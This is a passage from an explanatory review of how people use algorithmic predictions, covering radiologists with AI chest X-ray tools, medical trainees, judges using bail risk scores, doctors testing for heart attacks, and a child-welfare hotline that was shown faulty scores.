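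Here ω is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, A is the AI's prediction, and H is everything the radiologist knows without the AI. The left side contains p, the radiologist's belief after seeing the AI's prediction, and the right side contains π, the correct probabilities. The last term, weighted by d, is the log-odds of the finding given only the radiologist's own information. The term before it, weighted by b, measures how much the AI's prediction should change those odds. It is the log of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent.

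The symbol s̃ stands for what the radiologist takes into account when judging how much the AI adds. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. A radiologist who allows for this conditions the likelihood ratio on their own information (s̃ = H). With signal dependence neglect, s̃ is empty and the radiologist treats the prediction as entirely new evidence. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d. A radiologist who makes no mistakes has b = d = 1 and s̃ = H.

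Suppose a radiologist gives a finding a 30% chance, or odds of 0.43. The AI's prediction has a true likelihood ratio of 4, but the ratio is 8 if the radiologist wrongly treats the prediction as independent of their own information. The radiologist's final odds are 0.43 multiplied by the ratio raised to the power b.

| How the radiologist uses the AI | Ratio used | b | Final odds | Final probability |
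|---|---|---|---|---|
| correctly | 4 | 1 | 1.71 | 63% |
| neglects dependence | 8 | 1 | 3.43 | 77% |
| gives the AI half weight | 4 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 46% |
| makes both errors | 8 | 0.5 | 1.21 | 55% |

The two errors partly cancel in this case. If training taught the radiologist to allow for the overlap but left the half weight in place, the final belief would move from 55% to 46%, further from the correct 63%.

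None of these errors would change the decision, though. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. Such a radiologist should recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above one third, and all four results are above that threshold.

### Why uncertain predictions do harm

Underweighting the AI can't explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight never expects to do worse with it than without it. Their belief moves in the right direction but stops short of the correct value, so if their decision changes, it changes to the one the correct belief would support. Signal dependence neglect, by contrast, can move the belief in the wrong direction.

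Suppose, for example, that 15% of patients have the finding and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken by itself, this prediction is a warning, because 30% is double the usual rate, and it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.4. But the radiologist has seen a suspicious shadow on the X-ray and also puts the chance at 30%. The AI usually gives 40% or more for X-rays with such a shadow, so a prediction of only 30% is mildly reassuring. Perhaps 25% of the patients for whom both estimates are 30% have the finding.

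The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate from 30% to 25%. If they treat the prediction as independent and give it half weight, they raise the estimate to 40%. This exceeds the threshold of one third, so they recommend a follow-up that they would correctly have skipped without the AI. The low weight makes the error smaller (at full weight the estimate would reach 51%) but can't turn the increase into the needed decrease.

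The data show the same pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than those who didn't, but they should have reported lower ones. In 22.5% of the assessments, radiologists should have adjusted their probability in the opposite direction from the one the AI's prediction suggested by itself. In these cases, assistance increased the distance between the reported probability and the reference standard by 0.042, while correct use would have reduced it by 0.085.

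### Estimating the correct belief

Researchers know the correct probability in a laboratory game because they designed the signals, but with real X-rays they have to estimate it. Agarwal and colleagues asked, in effect, how often the finding was present among cases with a given pair of probabilities, one from a radiologist working alone and one from the AI. Few cases share exactly the same pair, so they estimated this with gradient-boosted trees, a method that fits hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

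The trees predicted the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities, the AI's predictions and the radiologist's identity. The researchers trained separate models for each finding, with and without clinical history, each on 7,625 assessments. They divided the patients into 20 groups and predicted each group with trees trained on the other 19, so the trees never made predictions for patients in their training data. They also required that a higher probability from the AI or the radiologist never lower the prediction.

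The likelihood ratio then follows from Bayes' rule. If the radiologist alone put a case at 30% (odds of 0.43) and the trees predict 63% (odds of 1.71), dividing the second odds by the first gives a ratio of 4. To get the ratio that a radiologist with signal dependence neglect would use, the researchers predicted the verdict from the AI's output alone and divided the resulting odds by the odds based on the finding's overall frequency.

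The method assumes that the unaided probabilities capture everything the radiologist saw that overlaps with the AI's information. Two radiologists may both say 30%, one because of a faint shadow and the other because of the patient's fever, and they should then interpret the AI's prediction differently. The researchers partly address this by including each radiologist's probabilities for other findings.

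### The measured errors

Estimating the equation requires each radiologist's answers for the same patient with and without AI, so the estimates come from the 68 radiologists who read patients both ways. Agarwal and colleagues fitted one version in which radiologists neglect the dependence and two in which they allow for it.

The version with neglect fitted far better than the others, with a J-statistic (a measure of misfit) of 3.25, against 32.22 and 29.27. Its weights were b = 0.26 for the AI and d = 0.88 for the radiologist's own information. In the case where the radiologist's own estimate is 30% and the radiologist wrongly takes the ratio to be 8, these weights give a final probability of 45%, so on balance this radiologist would move too little towards the AI.

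The researchers also tested whether radiologists only revise their probabilities upwards, perhaps because they fear liability for a missed finding. They found that radiologists lowered their probabilities, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

The evidence for signal dependence neglect is firmer than the evidence for automation neglect. Some radiologists habitually report probabilities that are too high or too low, and in one robustness check the researchers corrected for this in the answers given without AI, but not in those given with it. The version with signal dependence neglect still fitted best by a wide margin, but the weights became 0.60 and 0.64, so the gap that defines automation neglect almost disappeared. Some of this change may come from correcting only one set of answers, but the check suggests that the very low weight of 0.26 depends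 on taking the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value.

### A rule for dividing the cases

If radiologists can't be expected to use the AI correctly, it may be better not to show them its predictions in some cases. For each AI prediction, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether it was best for the AI to decide, the radiologist to decide alone, or the radiologist to decide with the AI. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed finding.

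For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. At very high costs, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of these they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its assistance improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did better still. If radiologists combined the information correctly, they should see the AI's prediction in far more cases, and the AI should decide only 21% of cases alone when a missed finding costs $10,000.

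The calculation treats each finding separately, but a radiologist checking an X-ray for a broken rib will also see the lungs, so handing one finding to the AI saves little time. The rule also relies on average behaviour, but 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

### Which radiologists benefit?

A hospital that knew in advance which radiologists would benefit from the AI could offer it only to them. Agarwal and colleagues point to a follow-up analysis of their data that looked for characteristics predicting this benefit in 140 of the radiologists, across 15 findings. It measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and benefit as the reduction in this error with AI.

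The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, while their errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. When the radiologists are split in half by how much they actually benefited, the half that benefited more gained 0.47 points and the other half lost 0.36. No user feature could split them into halves with a larger difference.

The analysis tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools predict how much a radiologist benefits from AI. A model using all three features was tested on radiologists it hadn't been fitted to. Those it predicted would benefit more gained 0.07 points, while those it predicted would benefit less gained 0.09. None of the three features predicted the benefit by itself either. The margin of error was about 0.3 points for each group, so the result rules out a nearly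 perfect predictor but not a weak one.

One user feature that does seem to matter is how realistically radiologists judge their own accuracy. Martin (2026) found in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that those with more realistic beliefs gained more from AI assistance. This is plausible, since someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong also knows when to rely on the AI.

The AI's error was a much better predictor of how its assistance changed radiologists' error than their experience or specialty. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too low were associated with a 2.7-point fall in radiologists' error, and predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high with a 2.9-point rise.

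These differences don't show how wrong advice affects people, because nobody randomly assigned the AI's errors. The pattern also varied by finding and was reversed for bacterial pneumonia. An error model meant to warn people in advance would also need a substitute for the AI's error, such as the uncertainty of its prediction.

### Regression to the mean and split samples

The apparent tendency of weaker radiologists to benefit more from AI was a statistical artifact. It appeared in a simple analysis of the data, where the measured benefit rose by 0.36 points for each additional point of error without AI.

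Suppose all radiologists are equally good, with a true error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on any of them. By luck, some have a measured error of 8 without AI and others 12. With AI, both groups average 10, because luck in one set of readings doesn't carry over to the next. The AI then appears to raise the first group's error by 2 points and lower the second's by 2, so the "weaker" radiologists seem to benefit. This regression to the mean arises because the same lucky or unlucky result is used both to rank the radiologists and to calculate their benefit.

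In general, if u and a are a radiologist's true errors without and with AI, and e is the chance part of the measured error without AI, the measured slope is

[Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

If benefit is unrelated to skill, the covariance is zero and the slope should be zero too. But Var(e) remains in the numerator, so the estimated slope is 0.25 when chance accounts for a quarter of the variation in measured scores.

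The remedy is to use different patients for the two calculations. In the invented example, an analyst could rank the radiologists by half of their unaided readings and compute the benefit from the other half. Those who were lucky in the first half would average 10 points in the second, both with and without AI, so the false benefit would disappear. The follow-up analysis made fuller use of the data by calculating the benefit for one patient at a time and ranking each radiologist by all their other unaided readings.

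Splitting the sample removes Var(e) from the numerator of the slope but leaves it in the denominator, which makes any real slope look too small. The analysts corrected for this by dividing the slope by the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. After the split and this correction, skill no longer significantly predicted the benefit. Radiologists who were better without AI were still better with it.

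The same illusion may affect one result of the main experiment, that assistance helps unsure radiologists and harms confident ones, because Agarwal and colleagues sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided probability. A radiologist who happens to say 50% is necessarily half the scale away from a yes/no standard, and a second reading would on average be closer even without AI, while a radiologist who is confidently right can only get worse. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the AI gives the same prediction each time, so the finding that uncertain AI predictions do harm is more reliable. When estimating the weights in the updating equation, the researchers corrected for chance variation in the unaided answers by using other radiologists' answers on the same patient.

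### Does AI help make people err on the same cases?

Hospitals often rely on second opinions, which help only if the second doctor doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If all doctors consult the same AI, they might start to misdiagnose the same patients. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical trainees in China who were learning to tell benign from malignant lung nodules on CT scans.

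In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees attended a workshop on 10 cases and then diagnosed 30 scans. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have AI assistance during the workshop, the diagnoses, both or neither. The AI marked the nodule, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans. Surgery had confirmed the malignant nodules, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign ones, so the correct answers didn't depend on a panel's reading of the same images.

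He and colleagues then formed every possible committee of three trainees from the same group and let the majority decide. They compared the committees' accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent.

| AI assistance | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | If errors were independent | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
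| workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

Assistance during diagnosis made the trainees' errors less alike. Assistance only in the workshop made individual trainees more accurate but their errors slightly more alike, so committees gained less from combining their answers.

For each error, the researchers also counted how many others in the group had made it too. This count fell from 47 without AI to 41 with AI in the workshop and 26 with AI during diagnosis, but it falls automatically when people make fewer errors. If errors had been spread evenly over the scans, the counts would have been about 27, 24 and 20. The actual counts were 1.8, 1.7 and 1.3 times as high, so the workshop hardly changed how much the errors clustered, while assistance during diagnosis reduced the clustering considerably.

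The trainees' use of the advice explains why. Trainees who had AI only during diagnosis rejected 67% of its wrong diagnoses and 23% of its right ones. They therefore erred on 33% of the scans the AI got wrong and 23% of those it got right, which are fairly similar rates. The AI presumably helped many of them correctly read scans that most people misread, and its mistakes misled only a minority.

This result might not hold for another AI. All the wrong advice concerned five scans, and people may have resisted it because they found those scans easy. An AI whose mistakes are convincing could still make everyone err on the same patients. Also, the committees were simulated, and real colleagues who discuss a case may talk each other into a mistake.

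In the second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had AI assistance for the first 15 scans and none for the last 15. On the last 15, this group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. Its committees fell short of independence by 2.6 points, compared with 5.2. The group's errors therefore remained more varied after the AI was removed, at least for the rest of the session. All participants were novices, and experienced radiologists with settled habits might learn less from an AI.

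### The panel standard and newer systems

The chest X-ray results depend more on expert judgment than the lung cancer results do, because the five specialists' answers set the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' average answer as the standard instead, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists if those answers came from readings with clinical history, and 48% if they came from the X-ray alone. The participants' standard has its own bias, because it counts a mistake as correct if most of them make it. But whether the AI outperformed most radiologists depends on whose opinion counts as right, and with a different standard the delegation rule would probably give the AI fewer cases.

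The average effect of assistance varies less across the alternative standards, from a 0.006 reduction in error to a 0.019 increase, so none shows a large benefit. The researchers report that their findings on when assistance helps or harms also hold under these standards.

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 and the shares in the delegation rule describe one AI system, whose model dates from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues first released their study in 2023. A more accurate model would probably give fewer predictions in the uncertain middle range, where assistance did harm. If it also read the clinical history, radiologists would have less to add, and its information would overlap more with theirs, so neglecting the overlap would be a bigger mistake. The 2019 model showed only probabilities, while a system that marks the suspicious area or drafts a report gives radiologists more to check. The researchers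 leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

Radiologists may also change how they use an AI over time, which an experiment with a few dozen patients can't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. In the updating equation, the weight on the AI may have grown. It is unclear whether this made their diagnoses more accurate, because radiologists would also reject fewer clots if they stopped checking the AI's reports.

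## Records from courts, child welfare and hospitals

Experiments have a right answer for every case, such as a panel's verdict on an X-ray. Courts, hospitals and child-protection agencies record far more decisions, and these have real consequences, but for many nobody learns the right answer.

The main reason is selective labels. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a trial date or commit a new offence only if a judge releases that defendant, so the records don't show when a judge has jailed someone harmless. Similarly, a patient the doctor didn't test for a heart attack has no test result, although a later emergency may reveal the mistake.

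The person deciding may also know things that aren't in the data. A judge can see how a defendant behaves, and a hotline worker hears the caller. When a judge releases someone with an alarming criminal record, an analyst can't tell from that record whether the judge made a mistake or had a good reason.

Finally, the decision-maker may have aims besides the outcome the analyst measures. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of sentencing, where judges consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending. Their sentences aren't necessarily wrong just because a model predicts reoffending better than they do. Bail is better suited to this comparison because the law makes it depend on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. But practice can differ from the law. *Assessing the Risks of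 Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who cited risk scores selectively at pretrial hearings, to justify punitive measures while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny.

In child welfare, the decision can also change the outcome. If an investigation prevents harm to a child, it may look like a false alarm in the records. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that existing methods of correcting for an imperfect outcome measure become unreliable when decisions affect outcomes.

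### Bounds from two judges

Comparing people who decide similar cases can partly make up for missing outcomes. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge in the same court each hear 1,000 comparable cases. A defendant is "safe" if they would not be re-arrested before trial if released.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 850 |
| Re-arrests among those released | 140 | 210 |
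| Released and safe | 560 | 640 |
| Detained, behaviour unknown | 300 | 150 |

The strict judge's records don't show how many of the 300 detained defendants are safe, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 300. The lenient judge's records narrow this range. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 150 more, those 150 account for the 70 additional re-arrests, and the other 80 are safe. So at least 80 of the 300 people the strict judge detained are safe. Both judges would detain the remaining 150, and if all of them are safe too, the total reaches its maximum of 230.

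This calculation assumes that the two caseloads contain equally many safe defendants. That is plausible on average when a court assigns cases by rota, but with 1,000 cases per judge, chance could still move the lower bound of 80 by about 40 in either direction. The calculation also assumes that release has the same effect under both judges. If the lenient judge orders more supervision, which prevents some re-arrests, the strict judge's detainees will look safer than they are.

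The bounds hold even if the lenient judge would detain some people the strict judge would release. The lenient judge's caseload contains between 640 and 790 safe defendants. If the strict judge's caseload contains the same number, and 560 of them were released, then the strict judge detained between 80 and 230 safe defendants. The assumption that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases only helps to describe the people they disagree about. If it holds, 47% of those people were re-arrested, compared with 20% of the people the strict judge released.

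Detaining a safe person may still have been reasonable if the strict judge estimated the 47% risk correctly and considered it too high. To find out whether a judge predicts badly, an analyst has to compare the people the judge detains with those they release.

### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison with data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only the risk of missing a court date. The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees to predict this risk from age, the current charge and the criminal record, and tested the predictions on 110,938 other cases. The judges also had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the study compares the model with judges who already had a simple aid.

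Among the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%. The model predicted that 62.6% of those released would miss a court date, and 56.3% did. The judges had chosen these people over others with similar records, so any unrecorded signs of reliability they saw should have made the rate much lower than predicted, but it was only slightly lower.

But a judge might knowingly accept a risk of 56%. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into fifths by how many defendants they released. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, judges' caseloads looked alike on average. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If these two groups had ranked defendants by the model's predicted risk and differed only in how much risk they accepted, all the additional detentions would have come from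 the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only 33% did.

The additional detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%, while detaining the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. The stricter judges could also have achieved the 9.9% reduction by detaining 2.8 percentage points more defendants than the lenient judges, instead of 6.6.

The comparison doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, because it only adds detentions to a group that the lenient judges released. If stricter judges had useful private information, their results would reflect it. But the conclusion would not hold if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risky people from unrecorded signs, because the calculation keeps all of their detentions and attributes the result to the model. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and didn't find it.

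The study's best-known result needs a stronger assumption. In the journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimate that releasing people in order of predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. This policy would release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers estimated what those people would have done by assuming they would behave like released defendants with similar records.

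Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60, and 12 of those miss a court date. The method assumes that 20% of the 40 detained defendants, or 8 people, would also have missed one if released. If the judge detained these 40 for a reason that isn't in the records, the true number might be 20, and releasing them under the model's policy would lead to 12 more missed court dates than the simulation predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues report qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about unrecorded information, but the exact percentages depend on it.

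The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded features. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release gave better results than the judges achieved. If the unrecorded factors that made judges depart from their usual pattern had been useful, the judges should have done better than the model. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that these factors, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly add noise.

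### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used a similar approach to study how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for decisions that didn't fit the prediction. They used the patients' later health to judge whether the doctors had made mistakes or had relevant information that the model lacked. Doctors tested some patients with predictably low risk, who didn't benefit, and failed to test others with high risk.

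Finding both over-testing and under-testing helps to rule out an explanation based on incentives. Suppose a test is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%. A doctor who earns money from every test might over-test by testing everyone above 2%, but would still test everyone above 5%. A doctor who tests patients at 2% but not patients at 10% must be ranking them differently from the model. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that incentives alone can't easily explain the pattern and that it points to systematic errors in judgement.

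Unrecorded information is a bigger problem for the finding of under-testing than for the finding of over-testing. Doctors presumably test the low-risk patients who worry them most. If even these patients don't benefit, testing others with the same predicted risk would probably be no better, so doctors' private information strengthens the evidence of over-testing. But a doctor may have a good unrecorded reason not to test a high-risk patient, such as the patient being too frail for the treatment that would follow.

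A natural experiment addresses this concern. Staff on some hospital shifts test more patients than staff on others, and if the shift on which patients arrive has little to do with their health, comparing shifts works like comparing strict and lenient judges. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that this comparison confirmed both findings.

They also offer tentative evidence that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms that are salient or typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. An error model could therefore include chest pain as a case feature that raises the predicted chance of over-testing and lowers that of under-testing.

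### Can any risk threshold explain the decisions?

Studies of bail and of heart attacks both face the objection that the analyst doesn't know what the decision-maker wanted or knew. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out the conditions under which an analyst can still identify systematic prediction mistakes from records, and derives a statistical test for them. The test applies to decisions such as hiring, medical diagnosis and pretrial release.

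A simplified example shows how such a conclusion is possible. A judge releases 100 younger defendants, and the police re-arrest 40 of them. The judge also detains 100 older defendants, and a more lenient colleague's records show that at most 30 of them would have been re-arrested if released. Suppose the judge predicts risk correctly and releases everyone whose risk is below a single threshold. The threshold must be at least 40%, because the released group's average risk is 40%. But it can't be above 30%, because the detained group's average risk is at most 30%. No threshold meets both conditions, so the judge must have misjudged the risk of at least one group.

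Private information can't explain this contradiction. A judge who used it correctly would release only people whose risk was below the threshold and detain only people whose risk was above it, so each group's average risk would also be on the correct side of the threshold. The contradiction could instead come from the judge's aims, since a judge who thinks jail does more harm to young people might set the threshold at 45% for them and 25% for older defendants. The analyst must therefore assume that age affects the judge's predictions but not how much risk the judge finds acceptable.

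Because this reasoning relies on such weak assumptions, it misses many mistakes. If the lenient colleague's records had shown only that at most 50 of the older defendants were risky, a threshold between 40% and 50% could have fit both decisions. The judge might still be predicting badly, but no one could prove it from the records.

### Judges who override a risk score

In each of these studies, the researchers built their own model, and the judges and doctors never saw its predictions. By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies decisions by judges who see a tool's risk scores and may override its recommendation. The data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases, but judges released 54% of these defendants. They overrode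 12% of its recommendations to release.

A judge's defendants may commit fewer offences because the judge releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before trial) there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Fixing the release rate separates poor ranking of defendants by risk from a preference for strictness, much as Guo and colleagues separated discrimination loss from reliance loss.

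The tool would release some people whom judges detained, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. In the two-judge example, the judge who releases 70% of defendants has a re-arrest rate of 20%, and the judge who releases 85% has a rate of 24.7%. Extending the line gives a rate of 29.4% for a judge who releases everyone, which would mean 706 safe defendants, 146 of them among the strict judge's 300 detainees. This gives a single number instead of the range of 80 to 230, but it assumes that the trend continues. The researchers repeated this for groups below different risk-score cutoffs.

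Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges had higher misconduct rates among the defendants they released than the tool would have had at the same release rate (standard error 6.1 points). On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% did better than the tool. The version published in 2025 reports the same two shares.

This result depends heavily on comparing judges who had similar cases. If the researchers had instead assumed that either none or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, the share of underperforming judges could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The result depends much less on extending the line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still underperformed.

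Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released defendants at random, but the evidence for this is weaker. The standard error is 14.1 points, and the result relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if judges released everyone. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges would have jailed the safer people. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point. If the true value were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, about 21% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, making them riskier than those released.

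A judge's private information doesn't undermine the comparison with the tool, because any benefit from it would lower the judge's misconduct rate. A difference in aims could undermine it, for example if a judge accepts more missed court dates in order to prevent violent crimes. The researchers therefore weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated social cost, and found that 91% of judges underperformed. They also repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, and found that at least 74% of judges underperformed in each group.

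The study compares decisions by judges who had the tool with decisions by the tool alone, so it doesn't show whether the tool improved the judges' decisions. A randomised trial in a court can test this by giving judges the score in some cases and withholding it in others.

### Which judges do better than the tool?

Judges' performance was fairly stable over time. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how far the judge's misconduct rate would exceed the tool's. For every point of predicted excess, the actual excess in the later half averaged 0.69 points (standard error 0.27). An error model could therefore learn something from a judge's record.

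Most other characteristics of the judges had no significant relationship with performance, including experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and how often they overrode the tool. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to belong to the better group, with a standard error of 12 points. The researchers tested about eight characteristics, so one result this close to the significance threshold could be due to chance.

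Better and worse judges used the recorded information in nearly the same way, and models of the two groups' decisions performed about equally well. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the better judges get useful information from what the tool leaves out, while the others get noise. This argument is partly circular because the researchers had sorted the judges by their defendants' misconduct rates. If both models perform alike, the group with low rates will almost automatically beat its model.

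The judges' reactions to shocking events provide more independent evidence. Sometimes the police arrest a defendant for a serious violent crime while the defendant is awaiting trial at home. Such an arrest gives the judge who handles it almost no information about the next, unrelated defendants, and usually a different judge had made the release decision. Over the four shifts after handling such a case, the worse judges reduced their release rate by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate rose by 0.2. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is on the border of statistical significance. If it is real, a defendant with a given risk score is more likely to be mistakenly detained in the days after a shocking case. An error model would miss this unless its features included the judge's recent cases.

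At the same risk score, the worse judges were also 9.9 percentage points more likely than the better judges to demand money bail as a condition of release. Setting bail requires a guess about what the defendant can pay, and the tool's report contained no information about defendants' finances. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

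A judge may also follow a recommendation without finding it informative. Albright (2023) presents evidence that recommendations change bail decisions partly by changing judges' incentives. A judge who releases a defendant the tool did not flag is partly protected from blame if that person commits a crime. Judges' reliance on a tool, as measured from court records, therefore reflects fear of blame as well as beliefs about the tool. Albright also found that some judges followed recommendations more than others, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

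### Estimating errors without outcomes

Some researchers try to estimate error rates from decisions alone. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) treats a Virginia risk tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two error-prone measures of whether the defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. A statistical model infers this hidden outcome, and both sets of error rates, from how the two measures vary with each other and with the defendants' characteristics. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) presents software for such models and applies it to pretrial data from Prince William County.

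The Virginia analysis estimates that 17.9% of defendants would reoffend or miss court, and that the tool correctly recommends detention for 67.5% of them and release for 99.6% of the others. If so, about 97% of the people whom the tool flags would reoffend or miss court, which seems too high for a prediction of human behaviour. In New York, the 1% of released defendants with the highest predicted risk missed court dates 56% of the time and committed other new crimes 63% of the time. The hidden "truth" in the Virginia model may be closer to what the tool classifies as risky than to what defendants would do. In that case, the model would classify a judge's decision as wrong when the judge rightly disagrees with the tool.

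### A child-welfare tool that showed wrong scores

A software fault once gave child-protection workers wrong risk scores, which researchers couldn't ethically do on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the hotline where this happened, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 based on administrative data about the family. When the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

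The fault made some of the tool's inputs wrong, often by replacing a family's history with zeros. The researchers later recalculated the scores, and most were equal or close to those the workers had seen. The analysis covers 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction and leaves out those that the law required workers to investigate.

The tool changed which cases workers chose, though they still investigated about 45% overall. For cases that deserved the mandatory label according to the recalculated score, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. But workers didn't simply follow the displayed score:

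| Cases after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score equal or lower | about 30% |
| All cases displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret this as evidence that workers can override a tool when it is wrong. But the upper two rows don't show that workers noticed the errors. According to the recalculation, cases with an underestimated score are riskier than others with the same displayed score, so a worker who never looked at the score would also investigate them more often.

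Testing whether a wrong score misleads workers requires comparing cases with roughly the same recalculated score but different displayed scores. The researchers did this for cases that deserved the mandatory label. Workers investigated about the same share of these cases whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, so the low scores apparently did little harm. But the researchers attribute the rise from 58% to 71% to the tool, and if wrongly low scores didn't discourage investigations, it is unclear how much correctly high ones encouraged them.

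The recalculated score is also an imperfect reference standard, because it is itself a prediction. It may include information that nobody had at the time of the call, since records such as who the suspected perpetrator is can change as a case develops. An investigation could cause such changes, and the original score would then look like an underestimate because workers had investigated the case. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes mattered less than the software fault.

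They also checked what happened after investigations. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the hotline workers' choices without relying on the tool's own prediction. But the outcome is another human decision, and it exists only for families the hotline workers chose to investigate, so the records wouldn't show whether the families they turned away were equally in need.

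The hotline workers' overrides look much better than the judges', probably in part because the workers had to catch a different kind of error. They could open the administrative database and read the family history that the tool had counted as zero. The judges usually saw a score based on correct inputs, and to improve on it they had to predict a stranger's behaviour better than the tool did. All of the hotline workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well.

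## Randomised trials in live decisions

Court records can't show whether a risk score improves judges' decisions if every judge had the score in every case. In a randomised trial, chance determines which cases come with the AI's output, so the two groups of cases are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Laboratory experiments that give people wrong advice have this advantage too, but a live trial measures how the AI's output affects people doing their normal work, when the AI errs at its normal rate.

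Even with randomisation, nobody sees what would have happened after the opposite decision, so the problem of selective labels remains. In the assisted cases, there is also usually no record of what the person would have decided alone.

### A risk score for judges in Wisconsin

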